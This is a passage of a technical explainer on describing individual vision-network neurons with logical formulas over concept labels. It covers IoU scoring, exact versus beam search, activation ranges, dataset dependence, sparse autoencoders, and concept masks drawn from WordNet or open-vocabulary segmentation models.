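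In a real dataset, some formula would probably score higher without describing the unit correctly, because scene labels cover whole photographs and so carry some information about what else is in the picture. Suppose that 500 of the grass pixels are in photographs labelled "pasture" and 400 of these are near an animal. "Grass AND pasture" then scores 400 / 600 = 0.67, but it wrongly predicts that the unit will fire on the grass in an empty pasture and not on the grass around a dog in a garden.

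Something similar may have happened to unit 38, Mu and Andreas's unit for things on grass. Its length-3 formula, "lighthouse OR bullring OR batters box", scores 0.060. The length-10 formula adds "fairway", "water tower", "plane", "pitch" and "baseball field", among others, and reaches 0.076. These are mostly things that stand on grass or places covered in it. The word "grass" doesn't appear, and adding it wouldn't help much, since the unit responds to what is *on* the grass.

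Absence causes the same problem. Mu and Andreas describe unit 25 as responding to empty corridors. The formula "corridor AND NOT person" does not capture emptiness, which depends on every pixel in the photograph. Because NOT applies to one pixel at a time, the formula excludes only the pixels that show people, and the walls and floor of a crowded corridor still satisfy it.

*Logical Information Cells I* (2021) makes this distinction in its study of networks whose input shows a red and a green interval. Some of the propositions that it tests against a unit's activity are local, such as "red and green both appear at position a". Others are global. "The two intervals are disjoint" means that for every position x, red and green don't both appear at x. "They overlap but green is not inside red" means that there is a position with both colours and another with green alone. The words "every" and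 "there is" are *quantifiers*, and they range over positions. "Grass around animals" needs one too:

grass(x) AND there is a position y such that animal(y) AND y is near x.

AND, OR and NOT can't replace the second half of this, because its truth at x depends on the labels at other places.

Networks seem to rely on relations of this kind. Hernandez and colleagues used their labelling model to describe every unit in a ResNet-18 trained to classify objects. One unit's description was "space on the right side of a object, space above a bird". They then switched units off, 2% at a time, starting with those whose descriptions had the most prepositions. Accuracy fell much faster than when they chose units at random. The same happened when they started with the units whose descriptions had the most adjectives. Counting prepositions is a crude way to find relations, and their model sometimes described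 the surroundings of a highlighted region instead of the region itself, which could make a unit look relational when it isn't. Still, the result suggests that a vocabulary of nouns leaves out some of the units the network depends on most.

### Would a bigger vocabulary be enough?

If primitives can be combined only with AND, OR and NOT, any finite list of them must fail for some unit. There are far more possible images than combinations of labels, so some different pixels share all their labels. No combination of the primitives can describe a unit that fires on only one of two such pixels.

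A few primitives are enough to describe everything in a fixed dataset. For example, 10,000 images of 224 by 224 pixels contain about 502 million pixels. If we number the pixels in binary, every number fits into 29 digits, so 29 primitives of the form "the fifth digit of this pixel's number is 1" distinguish each pixel from all the others. Every unit then has a formula with an IoU of exactly 1. These formulas would be useless, because a reader would learn nothing from them and they would not apply to new images. We want primitives that people understand and formulas that stay short and still work on new images.

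*Truth and Knowledge* (2021) gives a reason to doubt that pictures have basic elements from which everything else can be built. Logic starts from atoms, such as propositional variables, but the paper calls descriptions of pictures "bottomless", because one can always look inside a part and find further parts. It also argues that no single level of detail is right for every purpose. A digital image does have a bottom, its pixels and their colour values, but nobody wants an explanation at that level. Above it, the right level of detail does seem to depend on the purpose. "Can" is a good basic term for someone sorting rubbish, while someone studying the cylinder unit needs to divide the can into its side and its ends.

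Cognitive scientists face a similar question about the mind. In *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, Rule and Piantadosi (2025) call a concept primitive if a given mind doesn't define it in terms of other concepts, so the same concept can be primitive in one mind and composite in another. They also describe a looser usage in research on library learning, where programs build up a stock of reusable definitions and any named term can count as primitive, even if it abbreviates something complicated. One of their examples, from a model of how children learn words, defines "x lifts y" as "x causes y to go up". A person who knows the word "lift" can use it without thinking about causes or directions.

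The simple model neuron of Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, discussed in *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (2026), illustrates the same point. It fires if enough of its excitatory inputs have just fired and none of its inhibitory inputs has. If the primitives are statements of the form "input j fired", every such neuron has an exact formula, and each input may itself be a neuron with its own formula. The paper cautions that an analyst assigns these formulas and that they don't establish how the animal itself represents the world. Likewise, "bottle" is a primitive in Broden because annotators had a label for bottles, which doesn't show whether the network treats bottles as basic.

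If primitives are relative in this way, "side of a cylinder" and "animal" don't have to be basic elements of anything, and someone can simply add them. The two additions do different things, though, and an old argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor helps to explain why. Fodor argued that a learner who forms and tests hypotheses can't gain the ability to express anything new, because each hypothesis is a combination of concepts the learner already has. Rule and Piantadosi compare this with the fact that no program written in Python lets Python express something it couldn't before.

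Defining "animal" as "dog OR deer OR ..." only names a combination of existing concepts, so the cells and the ceiling stay the same. A label for the sides of cylinders splits cells that no formula over the existing concepts could split, so it has to come from outside the vocabulary.

Rule and Piantadosi argue that a new composite concept can make a real difference to what people are able to think, because people have limited time and memory, even if they probably have no theoretical expressive power left to gain. Their argument is about minds, but it applies well to a search with a length limit, so defining "animal" can help even though Fodor's argument might suggest that it achieves nothing. In the example above, the best formula of up to three primitives scores 0.26. After someone defines "animal" and "food" from the ten existing names, the best such formula scores 1.00, although the ceiling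 was already 1.00 before.

Mu and Andreas already did something like this for text. Their NEIGHBORS operator replaces a word with an OR over the five words closest to it in meaning, according to a standard table of word similarities. If those five words are in the vocabulary, a formula without the operator could express the same thing, but it would be much longer.

It is harder to say how many terms would be enough. Fodor thought that nearly every concept with its own word, including "carburetor", is primitive, meaning that it isn't built from other concepts. If he was right, a vocabulary as rich as English would need a separate entry for nearly every word. Rule and Piantadosi put the number of entries in the English Wiktionary at more than 1.4 million, compared with the 1,105 concepts in the image experiments. But Rule and Piantadosi argue that most concepts do have internal structure. If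 so, a smaller set of basic concepts, with better ways of combining them, could cover a great deal.

One reviewer of Mu and Andreas's paper had a more basic doubt. The reviewer thought that a single unit, especially in the early and middle layers, usually encodes a mixture of "sub-facets" that are hard to describe to a person, and that features people recognise emerge only when several units act together. No list of human words would give a short and accurate formula for such a unit. This may well be true of many units, but it can't explain why the cylinder unit and the brown unit don't fit, since anyone can describe them in a few words.

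For units like these, the limits are practical. The side of a cylinder is easy to define in words, as the curved surface between its two flat ends. But the search can't compute an IoU without pixel labels that distinguish curved surfaces from flat ends, and no one has made those labels.

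## Finding out why a formula fits badly

Collecting new labels takes a lot of work, and a low IoU can have causes that new labels won't fix. The search may have missed a better formula. The threshold may hide part of what the unit does, or the probing dataset may lack the things that activate it. The unit may also respond to several unrelated things. Checking for these causes in roughly that order saves effort, because the early checks need only a computer and the later ones need people.

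### Too much or too little

A formula can score badly because it covers too much or because it covers too little. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* measures the two errors separately. *Activation coverage* is the share of the activation mask that the formula covers, and *detection accuracy* is the share of the formula's pixels that lie inside the mask. If we write r for coverage and p for accuracy, then

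1 / IoU = 1/p + 1/r − 1,

because the union is the formula's area plus the mask minus the intersection, and dividing by the intersection gives these three terms. Here are the scores for some formulas from the invented datasets above.

| Formula | Activation coverage | Detection accuracy | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| column OR can OR bottle | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| brown | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| brown AND (dog OR bread) | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

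The formula for the cylinder unit covers too much and needs a finer label, while "brown AND (dog OR bread)" covers too little and needs a more general one. Most real formulas have both faults. The paper reports an average coverage of 0.15 and an average accuracy of 0.18 for a ResNet-18 with formulas of up to three primitives.

### Did the search miss a better formula?

The easiest check is to write down the formula a person would expect and score it. If that formula, say "brown AND (animal OR food)", scores higher than the one the search returned, the search has failed. When nobody can think of a candidate, the ceiling from the previous section shows whether a better formula could exist.

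La Rosa and Gilpin offer a more thorough check, an algorithm that always finds the best formula of a given length. It avoids scoring billions of formulas by working out limits on their scores from simple counts. It first separates pixels with one label from pixels with several. For single-label pixels, the counts alone give the effect of each operator when a new concept is added to a formula. OR adds all the new concept's single-label pixels, AND removes all the formula's single-label pixels, and AND NOT leaves the formula's single-label pixels unchanged.

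For pixels with several labels, the effect depends on how much the formula and the new concept overlap, and the algorithm computes only the smallest and largest possible results. Suppose an image has 40 active pixels with several labels, of which the formula covers 30 and the new concept covers 20. Then between 10 and 20 pixels must belong to both.

- With OR, the new formula covers between 30 and 40 of the active pixels.
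- With AND, it covers between 10 and 20.
- With AND NOT, it also covers between 10 and 20.

The same reasoning applies to inactive pixels. Together these limits give the highest and lowest IoU that a formula could have. By assuming that the most favourable concepts come next, the algorithm also gets an upper limit for every longer formula that starts the same way. It keeps extending the formula with the highest possible IoU, and it discards any formula whose highest possible IoU is below another formula's lowest possible IoU. When nothing is left to extend, the best formula found must be the best overall.

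For 50 units of a ResNet-18, with Broden and a maximum formula length of three, the algorithm computed limits on the IoU of about 128 million formulas per unit but the exact IoU of only 47. It took 5,768 seconds per unit, slightly less than the plain beam search. La Rosa and Gilpin then compared the two methods' formulas in three networks. The IoU figures below are averages over only the units where the formulas differed.

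| Network | Units for which beam search missed the best formula | Mean IoU, beam search | Mean IoU, exact search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

In some networks, beam search often misses the best formula, but finding it would improve the fit by only 0.004. That is too little to explain why a formula leaves nine tenths of the combined area unmatched.

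The correction can still change what a reader concludes. For one unit, beam search returned "(table OR sink) AND white", with an IoU of 0.036, and exact search returned "(white AND table) OR sink", with an IoU of 0.040. Only the first formula requires the sink to be white. For another unit, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". The dataset contains no ball pits in dining rooms, so it cannot support the reading that the unit does not respond to them there. Exact search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same IoU and applies the exclusion only to flowers.

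The guarantee covers only formulas that use each concept once and grow by one primitive at a time, which excludes "(black AND cat) OR (white AND dog)". The algorithm is also much slower for units whose best IoU is below 0.04, which are the units that most need a diagnosis. La Rosa and Gilpin suggest using beam search for them instead.

Longer formulas are another option. La Rosa and Gilpin also used their limits to speed up beam search. On a dataset of 847 concepts that never overlap, searching for formulas up to length ten took about 17 seconds per unit, and widening the beam from 5 to 20 hardly changed the time. But even a beam of 20 would fail on the invented brown unit, because 60 formulas like "brown AND NOT table" tie for the top places.

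Longer formulas are also harder for people to use. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, asked people to mark which concepts from an explanation appeared in a photograph. Given eight concepts, participants recognised 72% of those present and took about 17 seconds; given 32, they recognised 57% and took 46 seconds. These explanations were weighted lists rather than logical formulas, but checking a long formula against a picture is much the same task.

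### Do weaker activations mean something else?

The usual threshold keeps only the strongest half per cent of a unit's activations. To study the rest as well, *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* sorts each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges using k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby numbers. Each range gets its own formula of up to three primitives. Using more than five ranges mostly produced the same formulas again.

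The paper calls a range "unspecialised" if its formula is a default label such as "black OR blue OR grey". The table gives results for the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18. The last column shows how often the network's prediction changed when the researchers masked the activations in that range.

| Activation range | Mean IoU | Unspecialised | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 93% | 9.7% |
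| 2 | 0.15 | 37% | 12.9% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% | 12.3% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% | 11.6% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 0% | 13.8% |

The least informative formulas have the highest scores. The weakest activations and the most common colours each cover much of the dataset, so they overlap heavily even if the unit has nothing to do with colour. Even untrained networks got default labels in every range, so a high IoU in the weakest range is not evidence that the unit detects those colours.

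Whether a range is unspecialised seems to depend on how close its activations are to zero. The ResNet-18 layer ends with a step that replaces negative activations with zero, so the weakest range lies just above zero. The paper's DenseNet-161 layer lacks that step, so activations near zero fall in the middle range. In that layer, 95% of the middle ranges were unspecialised, compared with 5% of the lowest and 5% of the highest.

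By contrast, the formulas for ranges 3 and 4 are nearly always specific, and masking activations in these ranges changes predictions almost as often as masking the strongest activations. The masking result is weaker evidence than it looks, because masking range 1, which is mostly unspecialised, also changed 9.7% of predictions. Still, an explanation based only on the top 0.5% of activations probably leaves out much of what a unit contributes.

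The formulas for a unit's different activation ranges are sometimes related. Unit 455 responds to streets in every range, and to more specific kinds of street at stronger activations. Unit 368, by contrast, gets "windmill", "closet" and "amusement park" in different ranges, which have no obvious connection. If the invented brown unit fired strongly on brown animals and foods and moderately on brown shoes, then "brown" and "brown animals and foods" would both be right, each for its own range.

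The paper also found that weaker activations often surround the object that causes the strong ones. But enlarging a 7-by-7 grid makes values fall gradually around any peak, so a middle range of activations will form a ring around the peak whatever the unit detects. Anyone who finds "grass around animals" only in a middle range should check the original grid before concluding that the unit responds to surroundings.

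### Would another dataset give a different label?

A search favours concepts that occur often in the probing dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how much the choice of dataset matters by labelling the same units of a ResNet-18 scene classifier twice, once with images from ADE20K and once with images from Pascal, both part of Broden. They used single concepts, as in Network Dissection. Of 123 units, 60 received very different labels.

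| Unit | Best label with ADE20K | IoU | Best label with Pascal | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 318 | computer | 0.079 | tv | 0.251 |
| 435 | runway | 0.071 | airplane | 0.189 |
| 239 | pool table | 0.069 | horse | 0.171 |
| 257 | tent | 0.042 | bus | 0.279 |
| 446 | pool table | 0.193 | tv | 0.086 |

The labels for units 318 and 435 are easy to reconcile, since computers have screens and aeroplanes stand on runways. The labels for unit 239 are harder to reconcile, and the unit may respond to pool tables and horses separately or to something they share, such as a broad body on legs.

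Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the labels differ because the datasets contain different things. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20K's. The researchers also considered whether the units were polysemantic, but found that each dataset's highest-scoring concept usually scored below 0.04 in the other dataset. These low scores don't rule out polysemanticity, because a rare concept can't score well. If a unit's mask has 1,000 pixels and the dataset has only 30 pixels of horse, the IoU for "horse" is at most 0.03, even if the unit fires on all 30. Detection accuracy would then be 1.0, so it is the better score for checking a rare concept.

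Methods that describe whole layers have the same problem. One such method represents each concept as a direction in a layer, meaning a particular mixture of the layer's units. Ramaswamy and colleagues used each of the two datasets to compute directions for the same 32 concepts. The two directions for a concept had an average similarity below 0.1, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles.

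They recommend a probing dataset that resembles the network's training data. This is sensible, though few datasets have detailed concept labels, so there may be little choice. Even a person without a second labelled dataset can run the unit on unlabelled pictures and look at the ones that activate it. With street photographs, the label for the cylinder unit might be "column", and with kitchen photographs it might be "can". The labels would disagree although the unit detects only one thing. (Annotators' mistakes can also change a label, a problem for the next section.)

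### One thing without a name, or several things?

As the vertical-rails unit showed, we can't tell from a formula that joins unrelated words whether a unit is polysemantic. Hernandez and colleagues' unit for dog faces and cupcakes seems a clearer case of a unit that responds to two separate things, but even dog faces and cupcakes look somewhat alike. Counts of polysemantic units, such as Mu and Andreas's 31%, therefore depend on who judges whether two things are alike.

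Testing people instead of asking their opinion makes this less subjective. Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020), in *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, designed two tests for groups of images that a network has put together. In the *learnability* test, a person sees some images from a group, then picks which of two new images belongs to it. In the *describability* test, the person makes the same choice after seeing a short written description instead of the example images. Guessing gives 50% accuracy in both. The tests also work for a single unit, because the images that activate it above a threshold form a group.

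Laina and colleagues applied the tests to groups from SeLa and MoCo, two networks trained on unlabelled images. They sorted the groups by *purity*, the share of a group's images that carry its most common label in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. Low purity means that no ImageNet label fits the group well. In the learnability test, the wrong image came from anywhere outside the group in the easier version and from the most similar other group in the harder one.

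| Purity of the group | SeLa, random wrong image | MoCo, random wrong image | SeLa, similar wrong image | MoCo, similar wrong image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 71.8% | 89.8% | 55.3% | 56.8% |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 94.2% | 93.8% | 60.0% | 63.2% |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 98.8% | 99.2% | 72.2% | 74.8% |

For comparison, people reached 99.0% on ImageNet's own categories in the easier version. They reached about 94% on groups in which fewer than half of the images shared a label, so people can understand a group even when it matches a list of labels badly. But their understanding was often rough. They could tell a group from random pictures, but in the harder version they had trouble telling it from its nearest neighbour. For the cylinder unit, the wrong images should therefore include boxes, cones and the lids of cans, because random pictures would be too easy to rule out.

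The difference between scores on the two tests shows how much a description loses. If people do well with examples but badly with a description, the group makes sense but the description is inadequate. Laina and colleagues note that a describability score depends on both the group and the wording, so it is worth trying several descriptions before deciding that words can't capture the group. Vertical rails and the sides of cylinders should score well on both tests, which would show that the problem is only the method's vocabulary.

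A unit that responds to both dog faces and cupcakes would probably score well too, because someone who has seen examples of both can recognise more of both. A good score therefore doesn't show that a unit detects one thing. The test would be better if it showed examples of only one kind and asked about the other. After seeing cradles and fire escapes with their bars highlighted, most people would probably pick a picket fence over a picture without rails, but few would pick a cupcake after seeing only dog faces. The examples should include moderate activations as well as the strongest, because the strongest can mislead.

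The brown unit would fall somewhere in between. After seeing brown dogs and deer, people might choose a loaf of bread over a blue car because the loaf is brown, but they would surely choose a white horse over the loaf. The unit's two halves share only part of their description, and whether that makes it polysemantic depends mostly on how the term is defined.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

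A network may have polysemantic units because it has to represent more features than it has units. In *superposition*, each feature corresponds to a direction in the layer, and there are more directions than units. The following example has three features and two units, and leaves out the step that sets negative activations to zero.

| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| dog faces | 0.87 | 0.5 |
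| cupcakes | −0.87 | 0.5 |
| car doors | 0 | −1 |

Unit 2 fires equally on dog faces and cupcakes, so its formula would be "dog face OR cupcake", but the two units together distinguish the features. To measure how strongly a feature is present, we multiply each unit's activation by the feature's entry for that unit and add the results. A picture of a dog face gives activations of 0.87 and 0.5, so the total is 1 for the dog-face feature and −0.5 for each of the other features. If we ignore negative totals, only the dog-face feature remains, which is correct.

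If a dog face and a cupcake appear together, the activations are 0 and 1, and each feature has a total of 0.5. If all three things appear, the activations cancel to zero, so the information is lost. Superposition therefore works only when most features are absent from most inputs.

A *sparse autoencoder* tries to undo this arrangement. It is a small extra network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. If h is the layer's activations, the autoencoder computes

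f = max(0, Wh + b) and ĥ = Df + c,

where f is the longer list and ĥ is an attempt to rebuild h from it. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to make |h − ĥ|² + λ Σf as small as possible. The first term rewards accurate rebuilding, and the second penalises large entries in f, so the autoencoder does best if it explains each input with only a few of them. In the example, we would hope for three entries, one each for dog faces, cupcakes and car doors.

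Each entry in f acts as a new unit that may be much cleaner than the old ones, but it still needs a description. Even if an ideal autoencoder produced an entry that fired only on the sides of cylinders, the best formula would still be "column OR can OR bottle", with an IoU of 0.30, because a cleaner unit doesn't add any labels. Splitting the brown unit into "brown animals" and "brown foods" would make each half simpler, but describing each half would still require a general word.

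La Rosa and Gilpin consider sparse autoencoders complementary to logical formulas. They point out that an autoencoder describes a layer as a whole without showing what each original unit responds to, and that finding out how the concepts relate to one another usually takes other tools. We can combine the two methods because the formula search needs only a yes or no at each position. If we run an autoencoder at every position of a convolutional layer, each entry in f has its own activation map, and the search can treat it like any other unit.

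The table lists the results that these checks may produce and what to do about them.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| A handwritten formula beats the one that the search returned | Search error | Use the better formula, and try a wider beam or exact search |
| The formula consists of a few common colours | Activations close to zero | Examine a stronger range |
| Different ranges get different specific formulas | One threshold hides part of the behaviour | Describe each range separately |
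| Two datasets give unrelated labels | The datasets contain different things, or the unit is polysemantic | Look at the unit's responses to unlabelled pictures |
| High coverage and low accuracy | Labels too coarse, or a missing relation | Add finer labels or a relational operator |
| Low coverage and high accuracy | The formula lists special cases | Add a more general label |
| People recognise each kind of thing only after seeing examples of it | Polysemantic unit | Try a sparse autoencoder, then describe each part |
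| People do well with examples and badly with descriptions | Poor wording, or no suitable words | Try other descriptions or coin a term |
| People do no better than guessing, even with examples | No pattern that people recognise | Study several units together |

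## Adding concepts to the vocabulary

When the checks suggest that the vocabulary lacks a general concept, such as "animal", a computer can often build the mask for it from masks that annotators have already drawn. A finer concept, such as the side of a cylinder, needs newly drawn masks.

### General words from a hierarchy

WordNet, a database of English words, records which things are kinds of other things. A dog is a canine, a canine is a carnivore, and a carnivore is an animal. In *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Massidda and Bacciu used these links to make new masks without further annotation. They matched each object label in Broden to a WordNet entry and gave each more general entry the union of the masks below it. A pixel counts as "animal" if annotators marked it as "dog", "cat" or anything else on that branch. This turned 672 object labels into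 1,177 concepts.

A concept hierarchy makes it possible to describe the unit for brown animals and foods. In the invented dataset, the hierarchy derives "animal" and "food" from the ten specific names, and beam search can then find the right formula. "Animal" alone scores 500 / 1,500 = 0.33, higher than "brown" at 0.25. "Animal OR food" scores 1,000 / 2,000 = 0.50, and adding "AND brown" raises the score to 1.00. The formula also covers brown horses, because WordNet places horses under "animal". Massidda and Bacciu score only single concepts, so finding this formula would require passing their masks to a formula search, which accepts masks from any source.

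A more general concept doesn't always match a neuron better. For unit 196 in a late layer of a ResNet-18, Massidda and Bacciu report an IoU of 0.098 for "house", 0.035 for "shelter" and 0.031 for "building". The two broader concepts cover many pixels where the unit doesn't fire. The best concepts by detection accuracy are "bandstand" (0.63), "pavilion" (0.57), "shed" (0.47), "greenhouse" (0.40) and "circus tent" (0.40). The unit may respond to small free-standing buildings in general, a class between "house" and "building" in generality.

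Massidda and Bacciu added concepts through WordNet, and these made up more than half of the distinct concepts that matched some unit in an AlexNet. This fraction overstates the gain, because a general concept with only one labelled kind below it has the same mask as that kind. If "dog" is the only canine labelled in the dataset, every unit that matches "dog" also matches "canine".

The hierarchy also shows which units are related. Massidda and Bacciu found 27 units in the AlexNet that matched six clothing concepts, such as "shirt", "trouser" and "garment". Switching off all 27 lowered the network's accuracy on clothing stores by 8 percentage points, compared with 5 when only the units for "jersey" were switched off. Switching off more units was bound to do some extra damage, but most of the lost accuracy was on related scenes such as gift shops and dressing rooms.

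A hierarchy doesn't help with the sides of cylinders, because taking unions of existing masks leaves the ceiling at 0.30. WordNet groups things by what they are, not by their shape, so it can't help with the units for vertical rails and domes either.

### Letting a model draw the masks

La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, replace the annotators with an *open-vocabulary segmentation model*, mainly CAT-Seg. This kind of model takes an image and a list of phrases and labels each pixel with the phrase that fits it best. Most of these models build on a network trained on captioned images, which turns pictures and text into lists of numbers that are similar when the text fits the picture. They can therefore be applied to phrases for which nobody has drawn a mask.

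Their procedure has four steps:

1. The user writes several lists of concepts, each for one level of detail or one kind of property. There might be a list of objects, a list of parts and a list of colours. No concept may appear on two lists.
2. The segmentation model goes through the probing dataset once for each list, and each time it gives every pixel exactly one concept from that list.
3. A beam search finds the best formula of up to three primitives for each of five activation ranges, using the masks from all the lists.
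4. The user compares the formula with the images and may add or remove concepts. The model then redraws the masks for the lists that changed.

Each pixel gets only one concept per list, so two concepts on the same list never overlap, and joining them with AND always gives an empty mask. If "brown" and "animal" were on one list, each pixel of a brown dog would get one label or the other, and "brown AND animal" would match nothing. La Rosa and Gilpin similarly warn about putting "cat" and "animal" on one list, because the label for a cat would then depend on biases the segmentation model picked up in training.

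For the brown unit, a user could therefore put colours on one list and broad kinds, such as "animal", "food", "plant" and "furniture", on another. This makes "brown AND (animal OR food)" available without WordNet or any annotations of dogs or loaves. The colour masks don't need a segmentation model, since a simple program can name colours from the pixel values, as in Broden.

A user can also search one list at a time. For a unit in a bird classifier, La Rosa and Gilpin got the highest score by searching all the lists together. Searching only the list of whole birds showed that the unit responds to certain species and colours, and searching only the list of parts showed which parts of those birds it responds to. The combined formula left out some of this because it could contain only three primitives.

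### Do the masks have to come from people?

La Rosa and Gilpin tested whether model-drawn masks give worse explanations by explaining the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. They used images from ADE20K, which already have human masks, and gave CAT-Seg the same 150 labels the annotators had used. They also tested a *closed-vocabulary* segmentation model, which recognises only the categories of COCO, another annotated image collection. The table gives the mean IoU of the formulas.

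| Activation range | Human masks | Closed vocabulary | Open vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.219 | 0.215 | 0.212 |
| 2 | 0.132 | 0.130 | 0.130 |
| 3 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.070 | 0.065 | 0.079 |

The open-vocabulary figure for range 3 comes from the paper's appendix. The main text gives 0.130, apparently because it prints the row for range 2 twice.

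The three methods score about the same, so doing without human annotators makes little difference on these images. IoU measures only how well a mask matches the unit's activations, so the slightly higher score in range 5 doesn't show that CAT-Seg draws better masks than people do. A segmentation model may make the same mistakes as the network under study. If both confuse water tanks with arcade machines, "arcade machine" will get a good score for a unit that responds to water tanks.

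La Rosa and Gilpin repeated the comparison for 50 units on six other annotated datasets. In the strongest range, the open vocabulary scored within 0.005 of human masks on five of the datasets. On the sixth, Pascal VOC, it scored 0.051 and human masks scored 0.077. Pascal VOC names only twenty kinds of object, and human annotators can leave a pixel blank if it shows none of them. A segmentation model that has to choose from the list will mislabel a wall or a patch of sky, which probably explains the open vocabulary's lower score.

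### A bird classifier with no masks

The method is meant for unannotated datasets. La Rosa and Gilpin tested this case on a ResNet-50 that identifies bird species in CUB, a collection of bird photographs. They explained all 2,048 units in the network's last convolutional layer.

The bird concepts started from CUB's long list of terms for describing birds, which was refined over several rounds. The final set has concepts for species ("black footed albatross"), colours, body shapes ("long-legged bird"), parts, coloured parts ("blue bird's wing"), part shapes ("curved bird's bill") and part patterns. It also includes the ADE20K labels, in case some units responded to water or other backgrounds.

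There were no suitable human masks for these photographs, so for comparison they ran the bird classifier on ADE20K's pictures of rooms and streets and used that dataset's masks. The table gives the results for the strongest activation range.

| Source of masks | IoU | Activation coverage | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human masks, on ADE20K images | 0.052 | 0.144 | 0.100 |
| Closed vocabulary | 0.029 | 0.674 | 0.033 |
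| Open vocabulary | 0.077 | 0.188 | 0.131 |

The closed vocabulary has the word "bird" but no words for species or parts of birds. Its formulas cover two thirds of the strongest activations, but only about 3% of the pixels they cover are active. We would expect this if a unit responds to a beak and the best available label covers the whole bird. In the weakest range, where general words are good enough, the closed vocabulary scores higher than the open one (0.388 against 0.357).

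The comparison with human masks is less informative, because both the pictures and the labels differ. Among the best matches on ADE20K were "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, and "car", with 0.22. La Rosa and Gilpin treat these as hallucinations by a network shown unfamiliar objects. But 0.328 is a high score for this field, so the unit matched to "pool table" probably responds to something about pool tables, perhaps the expanse of green. That would be worth knowing, but "pool table" is a poor name for that feature in a bird classifier.

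The choice of segmentation model matters more for birds than for scenes. Four alternatives to CAT-Seg scored between 0.042 and 0.068 in the strongest range, and the lowest score is worse than that of the borrowed human masks. La Rosa and Gilpin had refined the concept lists with CAT-Seg, so the other models might improve with lists refined for them.

Computing time is a smaller obstacle than annotation would be, but the whole experiment still took about eight days on a workstation with one graphics card. CAT-Seg took about five hours to draw all the masks for the bird photographs, and the formula search took four to five minutes per unit.

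### What people thought of the formulas

La Rosa and Gilpin also recruited 100 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and kept the answers of 97. Participants saw a formula next to images in which only the strongly activating regions were visible. They rated how many of the formula's concepts met a criterion, from 1 (none) to 5 (all). The criteria were *alignment* (the concept appears in the visible regions), *precision* (it has the right level of detail) and *relevance* (it helps to tell the network's classes apart).

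| Network | Source of masks | Alignment | Precision | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | Human | 3.53 | 2.98 | 3.13 |
| Scenes | Closed vocabulary | 3.10 | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| Scenes | Open vocabulary | 3.53 | 3.19 | 3.34 |
| Birds | Human, on ADE20K images | 3.17 | 3.08 | 1.51 |
| Birds | Closed vocabulary | 3.83 | 3.22 | 2.59 |
| Birds | Open vocabulary | 3.32 | 3.27 | 4.30 |

The high relevance score of 4.30 may reflect the concept list more than the units. Almost any formula built from species, beaks and wing colours will seem relevant to identifying birds, even if it describes the wrong unit. Alignment is a better test of whether a formula fits its unit, and the closed vocabulary scores higher on it, with 3.83 against 3.32. But that is also weak evidence of a better fit, because the closed vocabulary's formula is often just "bird", which is true of every photograph in the dataset,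 and participants were reluctant to mark it down even when only a wing or a head was visible.

Each average in the table also probably covers only about seven units, because each method had 20 units per network and each unit came up in a question about only one of the criteria. No unit appeared under two methods, so some of the differences between methods may come from the units themselves. La Rosa and Gilpin conclude that measures such as IoU should remain the main way to evaluate these explanations. Still, the low relevance of the borrowed labels seems to be a real failing.

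### Where people and the model disagree

Different sets of masks can give similar average scores but different formulas. On the scene classifier, formulas from human masks and from CAT-Seg's masks shared 86%, 91%, 82%, 70% and 56% of their labels, from the weakest activation range to the strongest. The strongest range matters most to someone explaining a unit, and nearly half of the labels there depend on which masks are used.

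Some of the disagreements are harmless. One unit got the label "CD player" from human masks and "video player" from the model's masks, and a person would probably call both a media player. To find out how often a more general word would resolve such disagreements, La Rosa and Gilpin looked for WordNet entries that covered both labels, merged the labels and redrew the masks. Three rounds of this reduced the 150 labels to 101. They then sorted the remaining disagreements by how often the two labels occurred together in the images that matched the formula and activated the unit.

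| Relation between the two labels | Share of all concepts |
|---|---|
| WordNet has a useful general word for both | 4% |
| They occur together in more than 75% of the images | 8% |
| They occur together in more than 50% of the images | 17% |
| They occur together less often, or never | 19% |

These shares add up to 48%, slightly more than the 44% of labels that differed, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

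WordNet resolves few of the disagreements, partly because it has gaps. For example, it offered no useful word for "cushion" and "pillow". La Rosa and Gilpin also skipped entries they thought too general to be informative, including "container", "structure" and "artefact". These are roughly the entries needed to group a can, a bottle and a column, which confirms that a hierarchy of kinds is unsuited to describing the cylinder unit.

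La Rosa and Gilpin attribute the last two rows of the table to the limits of the concept list. In one example, the two methods gave a unit different labels based on different images. Both sets of images showed much the same visual pattern, but the list had no word for it, so each search returned an object that happened to display the pattern. A unit whose label changes with the source of the masks is therefore a good candidate for a new concept.

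### The shop-window unit

La Rosa and Gilpin use unit 1 of the scene classifier to show how to find such a concept. The unit's formula was the ADE20K label "trade name", which annotators also call "brand", with an IoU of 0.093. Trade names are a strange thing for a scene classifier to detect in isolation, though they appear on many shops.

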